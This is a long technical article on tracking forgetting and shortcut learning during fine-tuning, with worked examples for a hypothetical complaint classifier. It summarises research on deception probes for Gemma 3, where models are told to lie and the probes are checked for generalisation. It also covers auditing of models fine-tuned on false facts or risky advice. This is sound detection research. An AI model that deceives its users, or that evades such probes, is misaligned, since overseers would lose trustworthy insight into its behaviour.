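For full fine-tuning on satellite images, setting α to 0.5 raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, averaged over three new runs, and accuracy on the new task was still 94.5%. These models needed only about half of the weight change to do nearly as well on the new task, and the rest accounted for most of the forgetting.

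These results come from one family of image-text models and short training runs. Nobody appears to have tested whether CKA after one epoch predicts final retention in language models. Xia measured CKA on images from the new task, so the study doesn't show how well it would work on a retention set of unrelated inputs.

### Equal distances, unequal damage

Forgetting depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as how far they move, so the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ isn't enough to measure it, although it can be computed without test inputs. If the starting model's loss on general text is near a minimum, moving the weights a distance r in a direction with curvature λ raises that loss by about ½λr². For r = 0.1, the increase is 0.5 when λ is 100 and 0.005 when λ is 1.

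*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) calls this kind of mismatch a "drift paradox". In narrow fine-tuning, models whose weights had moved similar distances could differ greatly in how much general ability they lost.

The paper also reports "trajectory lock-in". Under fixed training conditions, loss on the new task and general ability change together along a single curve, and many methods for protecting the model only slow its progress along that curve. Such a method looks good after 500 steps because the model has learned less of the new task. A fair test would compare checkpoints with the same loss on that task. According to the paper, leaving the curve requires the weight changes to turn towards directions of lower curvature.

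In a similar case from Xia's study, training only the last block of the image encoder at a high learning rate changed the weights more than a gentler run that trained the whole encoder. Yet the model kept 83.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy after the last-block run and only 22.3% after the whole-encoder run.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* tested its own method, which shrinks the weight changes predicted to disturb earlier behaviour, on the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. One control was ordinary fine-tuning, scaled down to make updates of the same size. The other was the same method with its scaling factors shuffled within each block of weights. All three versions learned every new example. The original method kept 71.05% of previously correct answers, compared with 45.45% for scaled-down fine-tuning and 47.13% for the shuffled version. The comparison used a single random seed,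 but the gaps are large.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is the closest to the one the complaint company needs. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers it produced itself.

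At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered them substantially. To check whether answer formats alone explained the difference, the researchers ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the tuned models and compared the activations with the starting model's. They used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised tuning.

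Two models can perform about equally well on a new task even though one has changed far more than the other on unrelated text. The CKNNA values aren't comparable with the CKA values for CLIP, because CKNNA restricts the calculation to close neighbours, which changes the scale.

KL divergence from the starting model, measured on inputs from the new task, predicted forgetting best. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In experiments with a small image network, it explained 96%, compared with 52% to 55% for distances between activations and 34% to 58% for distances between weights. The comparison didn't include CKA, so it doesn't contradict Xia's results for that measure. Unlike CKA, a plain distance between activations grows when the whole space rotates or changes scale.

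The researchers attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the source of its training examples. The model trains on answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability, so it tends towards the correct solution closest to its starting behaviour. Supervised training could achieve the same effect. In the image experiment, the network had to name any even digit for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning.

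This explanation requires a task with several correct answers to choose from. Each customer message has only one correct label, so reinforcement learning might offer the complaint company less of an advantage. The company also can't treat KL divergence on customer messages purely as damage, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model's answers to those messages.

### The dip and the partial recovery

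Forgetting can be temporary. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B for 25 epochs on commonsense questions it had initially answered wrongly, and after every epoch they tested it on those it had initially answered correctly. Its accuracy on the second set dropped sharply while it was quickly learning the new answers, then partly recovered. Earlier research calls such a drop and recovery the stability gap.

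How much retention recovered depended on the training method. Two of the methods had learned all the new answers by the fifth epoch but settled at different levels of retention. Each curve comes from one run and has no error bars. The old and new questions also came from the same benchmark, so the dip might be larger or smaller on unrelated inputs.

If the complaint company measured retention only during such a dip, it might stop a run that would have recovered. Such a recovery is compatible with the early warning in CLIP, because Xia's result is about which runs forget more than others, and that order can stay the same while retention falls and rises in all of them.

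### Why high retention doesn't rule out a shortcut

Learning a shortcut may require only a very small change to the model. The starting model can already detect the word "refund", so fine-tuning could simply connect that word to the answer "complaint" in the last layer. Activations in all earlier layers would stay the same, with a CKA of exactly 1. Answers to recipe and geography questions, where the word never appears, might not change either. Retention would then be nearly perfect even though the model had learned nothing about complaints. If the company had also added a retention term to the training loss, a high score would be even less informative.

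Fine-tuning can leave activations looking almost unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and compared each copy's activations with the starting model's on held-out examples of its task. The table gives the final cosine similarities at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers tested. The last column compares the activity of features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model.

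| Task | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Responding to harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In the two earlier layers, the raw cosines were all above 0.99. Chopra concludes that the features change substantially even though the activations appear stable. As in the experiments by Galichin and colleagues, tiny changes in the activations may account for some of this turnover. The paper gives the lowest value as 0.509 in its introduction but 0.557 in its results.

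The raw cosine can stay at 0.96 even if fine-tuning replaces everything in the activations that depends on the text. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a text-dependent part of length 2, at right angles to each other. If fine-tuning replaced the text-dependent part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. CKA would detect this change because it subtracts the average activation first. Chopra didn't test for shortcuts, so the results show only that high raw similarity is common after fine-tuning, not whether the model learned the concept or a shortcut.

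Because CKA subtracts the average activation, it stays at 1 if fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training produces consistent shifts of this kind. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its starting version and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

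These average differences revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers translated them into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training material, depending on the type of model. Adding the differences to the activations made the models write text resembling that material. An AI agent with access to these results and five test questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions but no access to the activations.

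The researchers suspect overfitting. All the training texts shared a theme, so a model could lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they removed the shift, loss on the training material rose in all three models, and loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended facts less well. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

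The complaint company should therefore record the average shift on its retention set as well as CKA. A shift towards customer service or refunds would show that the training had affected unrelated inputs, but not that the model had learned a shortcut, because a model that had learned the concept from the same messages could shift the same way.

Low retention is just as ambiguous, since learning a new concept may require real changes to the model. When Xia trained only a classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, the model kept its zero-shot accuracy but reached only 85.1% accuracy on satellite images, compared with 97.2% after full fine-tuning. On traffic signs, LoRA preserved much more of the original model than full fine-tuning did but was about 14 points less accurate.

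## Reading the four curves together: a worked example with two runs

The curves for retention, direction stability and behavioural agreement can each look the same whether the model has learned the concept or the cue, so the company has to read the four curves together. The two runs below, which use invented numbers, show which curves separate a healthy run from a shortcut run.

### The two runs

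Suppose the company fine-tunes the complaint model twice, with different settings, and saves checkpoints at steps 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800. At each checkpoint, it refits a probe on target texts and uses that same probe for the target score, the score on the crossed set (same-probe transfer), the feature direction and the agreement with the model's answers. Each score comes from 1,000 texts.

| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 |
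|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, target score | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Run A, crossed score | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Run A, gain ratio | n/a | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Run B, target score | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Run B, crossed score | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Run B, gain ratio | n/a | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

The next table gives the other measurements at step 800. Kappa was 0.40 at step 0 in both runs.

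| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Cosine with the previous checkpoint's direction (noise ceiling 0.92) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Kappa between probe and answers on crossed texts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CKA with the starting model on the retention set | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Cosine with the "refund" direction | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The final transfer ratios are 0.36/0.43 for Run A and 0.02/0.48 for Run B. The final gain ratios are 0.28/0.31 for Run A and −0.06/0.36 for Run B. Run B has the higher target score at every checkpoint after the start, and it keeps more of the starting model intact. If the company looked only at the target score, stability, agreement and retention, it would choose Run B.

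If texts of each type are equally hard in both sets, the company can use the target and crossed scores to work out the probe's accuracy where "refund" points to the right label and where it points to the wrong one. At step 0 these accuracies are 62% and 54%. By step 800 they are 93% and 79% in Run A, and 99.9% and 4% in Run B. Run B's probe therefore labels almost every text by the word alone. Run A's probe mostly detects something else, but the gap between its two accuracies has widened since step 0, so it relies on the word a little more than before.

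The runs already differ at step 100, when their crossed scores are 0.68 and 0.60. The standard error of the difference is about 0.02.

### Why the other curves look alike

In both runs the direction has settled, since correcting the cosine of 0.91 for noise gives 0.99. In Run B it has settled much closer to the "refund" direction. The probe can follow the word closely even at a cosine of 0.65, an angle of about 49°, because the word's influence on the probe also depends on how far the word moves the activations. If it moves them five times as far as the concept does, as in the earlier example with perpendicular directions, a probe direction with components of 0.65 along "refund" and 0.30 along "complaint" gives the word about 11 times as much influence as the concept.

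If the probe and the model each label about half the crossed texts "complaint", a kappa of 0.80 means they agree on 90% of the texts. The model's accuracy is then within 10 points of the probe's, so it is between 76% and 96% in Run A and between 42% and 62% in Run B. High agreement is a problem in Run B because it links the probe's shortcut to the answers customers receive.

Without that agreement, the shortcut could be in the probe alone. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained classifiers on fixed representations from image models, using pictures whose texture was a cue to the label. As the cue's reliability rose from 0.10 to 1.00, average accuracy on pictures where texture and object conflicted fell from 0.569 to 0.114. The image models did not change, so the whole drop came from the classifiers.

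A probe fitted on crossed texts would have exposed the problem in Run B's agreement curve. If the probe classified 85% of the crossed texts correctly and the model only 52%, the two could agree on at most 67% of them, and kappa would be no higher than about 0.34.

The high CKA in Run B is unsurprising, because learning to follow a single word requires little change to the model. Transfer and cue alignment are therefore the measurements that separate these two runs, but the other curves can reveal different failures. If kappa had stayed at 0.40 in Run A, the model might still be giving customers poor answers even though its activations contained the concept. If CKA had fallen to 0.60, the company would need to check the model's arithmetic and geography before using it. If the direction were still turning at step 800, a probe fitted then might not work on a later checkpoint.

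Both decisive measurements cover only the cues the company has listed, so a model that relied on an unlisted cue such as "disappointed" could do well on both.

### Five other patterns

Real curves are often less clear than those of Run A and Run B. The table lists five common combinations and, for each, the likely reading, a rival explanation, and a check that can help decide between the two.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Rival explanation | Check |
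|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer score rises, but the model's answers on crossed texts don't improve | The activations contain the concept, but the answers still follow the cue | The model ranks the texts correctly, but its threshold for answering "complaint" is in the wrong place | Compute the AUROC of the model's own probabilities. A high value points to the threshold |
| Own-probe transfer is high and same-probe transfer is low | The probe fitted on target texts learned the cue | The model represents the concept along different directions in different kinds of text | Fit one complaint direction on texts with "refund" and another on texts without it, and compare them |
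| Both scores rise while retention falls | The model learned the concept and lost other abilities | Retention has dipped temporarily, or a new answering habit hides abilities that are still there | Measure again later in the run, and test the unrelated tasks with explicit instructions about the answer format |
| Both scores stay flat | The starting model already represented the concept, and fine-tuning taught it which answer to give | Training had no effect, or the probe reads surface words | Compare the scores at step 0 with a text-only baseline, and see whether the answers on crossed texts improved |
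| The target score rises first and the transfer score later | The model learned the cue first and the concept afterwards | The concept is slow to learn even without the cue, or the late rise is noise | Compare with a run in which the cue is uninformative, and repeat both runs with other seeds |

**Transfer without better answers.** This gap may be only a stage of training. At several points in training, Qiu and colleagues measured how well their networks' answers matched the concept before and after refitting the last layer on balanced data. Refitting helped most early in training, when the networks had begun to represent the concept but their answers still depended mainly on the cue.

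**High own-probe and low same-probe transfer.** Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how much transfer suffers when a concept has different directions in two contexts. If a researcher fits a class-mean probe in one context and applies it in another, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ),

where α is the cosine between the concept's directions in the two contexts, ‖u‖ is the distance between the class means in the new context, σ is the spread of the probe's scores there, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error is about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0. The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the researcher has centred the probe on the new context. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α went up and down during training and levelled off well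 below 1. Same-probe transfer can therefore fall because the two directions have moved apart, even if the probe never learned a cue.

For the complaint model, the two contexts are texts with "refund" and texts without it. The word is constant within each context, so neither direction can depend on it. If the two directions match to within the noise ceiling, the model represents complaints the same way in both contexts, and the target probe probably missed that representation because the word was easier to use.

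A mismatch between layers can also lower same-probe transfer. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted deception probes to four sizes of the language model Gemma 3. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on new examples from their own dataset, but between 0.15 and 0.87 on the other datasets. To test whether the choice of layer caused the low scores, Kumar applied each probe at its original layer, then moved its weights to the layer that worked best for the other dataset, and finally refitted it there on the original data. In the two larger models, these changes lowered the average AUROC slightly, by 0.048 and 0.028. Kumar concludes that the deception directions themselves differ between datasets.

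Kumar's results could also mean that each probe learned a cue from its own dataset. In one dataset, the honest and deceptive conditions differed only in the instructions given to the model. The model sometimes answered truthfully after being told to lie, and the probe detected these cases as reliably as actual lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction.

**Rising scores with falling retention.** Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, offer a way to test whether the fall in retention was necessary. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles among cities in the Americas or among cities elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The models whose weights changed least during fine-tuning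 tended to do better on the mixed questions (r = −0.40), so a large change is weak evidence against general learning.

When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the activations at one layer, models with poor representations of the cities could no longer learn even the training task well. Models with good representations still learned it and also did better on the mixed questions. The company could repeat a damaging run with such a penalty. If both scores still rose and retention improved, the model hadn't needed to change so much. However, the penalty doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. It roughly halved forgetting in one of the four models tested for it and made no difference in the other three.

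Suppose the probe scores stay near 0.90 on both sets while the model's accuracy on crossed texts rises from 60% to 88%. The model must have learned something, but probably not the concept itself, since the probe scores didn't change. This reading fits earlier studies that Yang and Park cite, in which fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms that pretraining had built. If accuracy also stays at 60%, the training probably failed.

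**A late rise in transfer.** Qiu and colleagues explain why the concept can take so long to appear. Let λ be the share of training examples in which the cue and the label agree. In their simplified model, once a network has made the best possible use of the cue, the gradient for learning the concept is

4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would be if the cue were uninformative. The complaint data have λ = 0.98, which gives a factor of about 0.08, or one thirteenth. The network is already 98% confident in the right label for most texts, so they leave little error for it to correct by learning the concept. The derivation covers a two-layer network under idealised conditions, so the figure is only a rough guide for a language model. It does suggest that a crossed score that is still flat at step 800 could rise later.

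### Why one run is weak evidence

The five checkpoints of Run A count as one test of the company's training method, because most of each checkpoint's weights come from the one before. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of that run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) averages over the checkpoints within each run before comparing conditions. Both papers count a whole training run as one replication, with its own random seed (the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples).

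Extra checkpoints from the same run add little precision. Suppose the crossed score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the limited number of test texts adds an error of 0.015 to each measurement. Averaging ten checkpoints from one run still leaves a standard error of about 0.08, while averaging one checkpoint from each of three runs reduces it to about 0.047.

The random seed can affect results far more outside the training distribution than within it. In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux later used. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT differed.

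On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the HANS pairs in which the subject and object trade places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Results were reasonably consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. Most of the variation was in the sixth, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, as it does in the reversed set for "refund". A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have found heavy reliance on the shortcut or much less.

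Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, re-examined these models by averaging the weights of pairs in different proportions. Mixtures of two models that relied on word overlap kept a low loss on MNLI, and so did mixtures of two models that didn't. Mixing one of each kind raised the loss. The runs had therefore ended up in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

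Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among models trained to recognise paraphrases, and followed them during fine-tuning. Some shortcut models near the boundary between the groups moved towards the better group, but those well inside the shortcut group became more firmly part of it. Further training can therefore help one seed but strengthen the shortcut in another.

Yang and Park found that results also depend on the starting model. Their 278 models had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, and after fine-tuning the median model answered 89% of the new training-like questions correctly. But accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. When they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variation. In a sample of 43 models with ten seeds each, it accounted for 74%.

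How much the fine-tuning seed mattered depended on the model. The two best models never scored below 0.31, and the two worst never scored above 0.10. For three models in between, changing the fine-tuning seed could determine whether the model generalised at all, and one of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31. BERT may have been similarly borderline on the word-overlap test, which would explain why McCoy and colleagues saw so much variation from a single set of pretrained weights. Most of Yang and Park's results come from an artificial task, but they also found differences between pretraining seeds in two small language models. The ten versions of Pythia-410M scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that required combining two facts.

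Some apparent variation between seeds is noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Correcting for the limited test set reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08 points, so seeds made little real difference to the smaller model but a substantial difference to the larger one. The company should use large test sets as well as several seeds, or it may confuse the two kinds of variation.

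Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain in a tutorial on reinforcement learning how the number of seeds affects the chance of a wrong conclusion. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two training conditions at the 5% level requires about

15.7 × s² / d²

runs per condition, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. If s is 0.10, a difference of 0.10 requires about 16 runs for each. A difference as large as the 0.34 between the crossed scores of Run A and Run B would probably show up with three. But three runs give a poor estimate of s, and a company that has trained only one doesn't have any estimate at all.

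### A control run without the cue

Run B's low crossed score could have a cause other than "refund". The crossed texts might be unusually hard, or the training set might be too small for the model to learn what a complaint is. A control run can test this by training the same way on data in which "refund" no longer predicts the label.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) provide a good design from image classification in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. In one of their experiments, every photograph had a digit blended into a corner. In the clean training data, the digits were random. In the skewed data, the digit was guaranteed to match the photograph's class in a fixed share of examples (15/16 or 127/128). Training was otherwise the same. They ran each experiment five times and measured shortcut learning as the extra error that the skewed training caused on clean test images.

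The company can do the same by editing its training messages so that "refund" appears in half the complaints and half the other messages. It should keep the word in the data, because deleting it would change what the messages contain as well as removing the correlation. The number of messages, settings, starting model and seeds should match the original run.

If the control scores 0.88 on the crossed set, the correlation between the word and the label is the likely cause of Run B's 0.52. If the control scores only 0.55, the model can't learn the concept well from this amount of data, or the test texts are too hard, and Run B's low score is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. The control also shows how much CKA falls when the model learns the task without help from the word. The crossed texts resemble the control's training data more than the original run's, so a gap of a few points doesn't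 show that the original model relies on "refund".

With a control, the company can also check whether fine-tuning damaged the representation of the concept or only taught the final classifier to use the cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov split the extra error into these two parts by training the classifier on clean data while the earlier layers learn from skewed data. Suppose Run B's model is wrong on 48% of crossed texts and the control on 12%, a gap of 36 points. If Run B's model would be wrong on 16% with a classifier trained on crossed data, 32 of those points come from the classifier's use of the word and 4 from a poorer representation. They train both versions in parallel, because retraining a classifier after the other layers are finished can teach it different features. In their image networks, the early layers contributed to the error mainly by encoding the cue, and the later layers mainly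 by losing features needed for the concept.

Controls are also necessary because a cue in the training data doesn't always produce a shortcut. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of fine-tuning language models on data with weak (10%) and strong (90%) spurious correlations. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers with and without accompanying sounds that could serve as cues. Classifiers learned to rely on wind to identify birds, for example, but removing the sound of a clock made no significant difference to identifying dogs.

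The company should run the biased and control versions with the same seeds and compare them in pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a permutation test for such pairs, which computes how often randomly reversing the sign of each difference would produce a total at least as large. Even if all the differences point the same way, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three pairs and about 0.03 with six.

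### Fixing the rules in advance

With six measurements at five checkpoints, the company has 30 chances to find a difference between two runs. Even if there were no real differences, we would expect one or two comparisons to be significant at the 5% level. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports a correction across all 290 of its tests. A simpler approach is to choose one main comparison before training and treat the others as supporting evidence.

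The company should also write down what it will conclude from each result. For example, it could decide to use the checkpoint at step 800 and six seeds for each version of the data. It would report a shortcut if the average crossed score was at least 15 points below the control's and the model's answers matched the word "refund" on more than three quarters of the texts where the word misleads. It would report no important reliance on the word if the gap was reliably below 5 points, and call any other result undecided.

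Kumar used this approach to test ideas about how models represent deception. Before collecting data, Kumar predicted that if deception had a single direction, a probe trained on one dataset would reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all the others. No probe reached 0.90 on any other dataset. Because Kumar had fixed the threshold in advance, Kumar couldn't lower it afterwards to save the idea.

The limits of 5 and 15 points are only examples, and nobody has validated general thresholds for any of these measurements. A transfer ratio or cosine that is reassuring in one model may mean little in another, because both measures depend on the layer, the probe and the texts.

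A company that often fine-tunes similar models could set thresholds by training some of them on data with known cue strengths. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned language models on data with shortcut strengths between 0.5 and 1, and used models trained on balanced data as a reference. The company could measure how often each model's answers follow "refund" when the word points to the wrong answer, then see which probe scores and cosines go with heavy reliance on it. It should test the thresholds on new seeds and at least one other cue, since thresholds that work for a conspicuous word may fail for a less obvious cue, such as message length.

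## After the reading: confirming a shortcut and changing the training

Run B's crossed score and feature direction suggest that it learned a shortcut, but both come from probes the company fitted itself. Before changing the training, the company should check the model's answers directly by removing "refund" from messages and seeing whether the answers change. If they do, the company can rebalance the data, keep an earlier checkpoint, limit how much the weights change or add a term to the loss.

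### Editing the cue

Suppose the company takes 400 messages that contain "refund", half of them complaints, and rewrites each one without the word. For example, "Thanks for the quick refund" becomes "Thanks for sending my money back so quickly". The right label stays the same, so a model that classifies by content should rarely change its answer. The flip rate is the share of messages for which the model's answer changes.

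| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change from "complaint" to "other" | 60 | 330 |
| Answers that change from "other" to "complaint" | 4 | 2 |
| Flip rate | 16% | 83% |
| Flip rate after a neutral edit | 3% | 3% |

The neutral edit replaces a word such as "parcel" with "package" and shows how often any rewording changes an answer. The flip rates have standard errors of about 2 points or less, so Run A relies on "refund" a little and Run B heavily. If the model samples its answers at random, the company should run each version several times. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses repeated sampling to test whether hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B, change a model's answers.

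Flip rates miss smaller effects. If the edit lowers the probability of "complaint" from 99% to 60%, the answer stays the same. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, therefore measure the change in probability for each pair of texts:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one that goes with the cue. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Among texts where the cue points to the wrong label, check whether the model gives that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. This needs no editing, so it quickly rules out cues that the model ignores.
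2. Have a language model remove the cue with a small edit. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same.
3. Average Δp over the pairs, and count the cue as one the model uses only if the fall is large enough and statistically significant.

Of ten tested features that predicted the label in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, BERT used nine and the related model RoBERTa used six, although both had trained on the same data. On film reviews, the procedure found no features that the model used. When a text contained several suspected cues, the editing model usually removed them together, so some of the effect credited to one cue may come from another.

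Bad edits can also cause flips. *DynaCF* (2026), which edits answers used to train reward models, rejects edits that are empty or change nothing, and normally requires at least 55% of the tokens to overlap. For mathematics, it requires at least 85% overlap, and edits must keep every number. The company should report how many edits it rejected, since the messages that are hardest to edit may be those where the cue and the meaning are most closely connected.

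A low flip rate doesn't rule out a broader cue, such as any mention of getting money back. The company can test for this by removing the whole topic from thank-you notes or adding it to them.

### Following token attributions

An edit test requires a suspected cue. Token attributions, which estimate how much each word contributed to an answer, can also reveal cues the company hasn't listed. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tracks these attributions through fine-tuning to find when they stop changing.

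The method begins with a fixed set of texts. After each epoch, it multiplies each token's input numbers by the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to them. It takes the absolute value of the result and divides by the total for the text, so that the shares add up to 1. Explanation drift is then

D_t = average over texts of [1 − ρ(a_t, a_{t−1})],

where a_t is the list of shares after epoch t and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens. Drift is 0 if the order stays the same. The Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP) is the first epoch t for which

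(D_t + D_{t+1}) / 2 ≤ the median of all the drifts in the run.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on film reviews and on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. Each run lasted five epochs, with three random seeds for each pair of model and task and 500 texts for measuring drift. The RSP was epoch 3 in every run. After that epoch, accuracy rose by at most one point.

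In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a special token to 80% of the training texts, but not to the validation texts. The token indicated the right label. The RSP was again epoch 3 in every run, so it didn't distinguish runs with a shortcut from runs without one.

The RSP's definition puts it at epoch 3 in any five-epoch run whose drift falls steadily, whatever the model has learned. Such a run has four drifts, D₂ to D₅, and their median is halfway between D₃ and D₄. The average of D₂ and D₃ is above that median, and the average of D₃ and D₄ equals it.

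A separate measure, the share of attribution that goes to the added token, was more informative. In the seed shown in the charts, this share peaked near the RSP while validation accuracy stayed high, so the model's attributions had become stable while giving the cue a large share. Peak validation accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the matching runs without the cue, but someone who had trained only the biased model couldn't have made that comparison.

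Drift can miss growing reliance on a cue. Suppose "refund" has the largest share of attribution in a message, and its share rises from 30% to 90% by the next epoch while the other words stay in the same order. The rank correlation is 1, so drift is 0. The company should therefore plot the share for "refund" directly and look for other words with unexpectedly large shares. It should check any suspicion with an edit test, because attributions are estimates and different methods can give different results.

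### Breaking the correlation in the data

Changing the data is the most direct remedy, because the model then gains less from following the cue. The company can edit its training messages until "refund" is equally common in both classes, as in the control run, or add messages in which the word misleads. Adding HANS pairs to BERT's training data worked in a similar way. The starting model and the loss can stay the same, but the company has to know what the cue is, and the model may adopt another cue still in the data.

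A simpler but wasteful method is to discard examples until all four combinations of word and label are equally common. Each of the two rare combinations has only ten examples per 1,000 of the company's messages, so a balanced set would keep 40 of every 1,000. Forty examples are too few to retrain a whole model, but if the company starts with many thousands of messages, the balanced set may be large enough to retrain the last layer.

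Ravuru and Srivastava used balanced groups this way, basing the groups on the cues their procedure had confirmed. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 points. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy on the worst group matched the 70.1% achieved by an earlier method that needed hand-labelled groups. Balancing the data didn't help on film reviews, where the edit test had found no shortcut, which is a good reason to run the test before paying for new data.

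If the company can't retrain the model, it can edit the cue in each new message instead. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* takes a weighted average of the model's predictions over versions of the text with different values of the cue. The best variant came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data. However, it needs a second model to edit every message. The right weights also depend on the training data, so estimating them from the model alone requires further assumptions.

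### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes no extra training if the company has saved one, but it helps only if the model was better at that point. In Run B, the crossed score rose only from 0.58 before training to a peak of 0.60 at step 100, so none of its checkpoints is worth keeping. In a run where transfer rises and then falls, as in the bird experiments, an earlier checkpoint could be a real improvement.

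The company should choose the checkpoint by its transfer score on development texts, not by when attributions settle (the RSP). Dhayalkar suggests that stopping near the RSP could preserve robustness but doesn't test this on transfer data. In the runs with the added token, stopping there would have meant keeping a checkpoint near where attribution to the cue peaked.

### Truncating the update

The company can also edit the weights after training. Sun and Troitskii subtract the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and write each matrix of changes as a sum:

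ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….

Each component responds to inputs along one direction, v, and changes the output along another, u, with strength σ. The researchers keep only the k strongest components and add them back to the starting weights. Weight interpolation instead shrinks all the components by the same factor.

They tested three models on four tasks with known shortcuts. In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups correlate with toxic labels, and in the other three tasks word overlap correlates with one of the labels. They measured the accuracy gap between texts where the shortcut helps and texts where it doesn't. The table shows the largest reduction in this gap achieved while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The numbers in brackets are the share of components kept.

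| Task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI (entailment) | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

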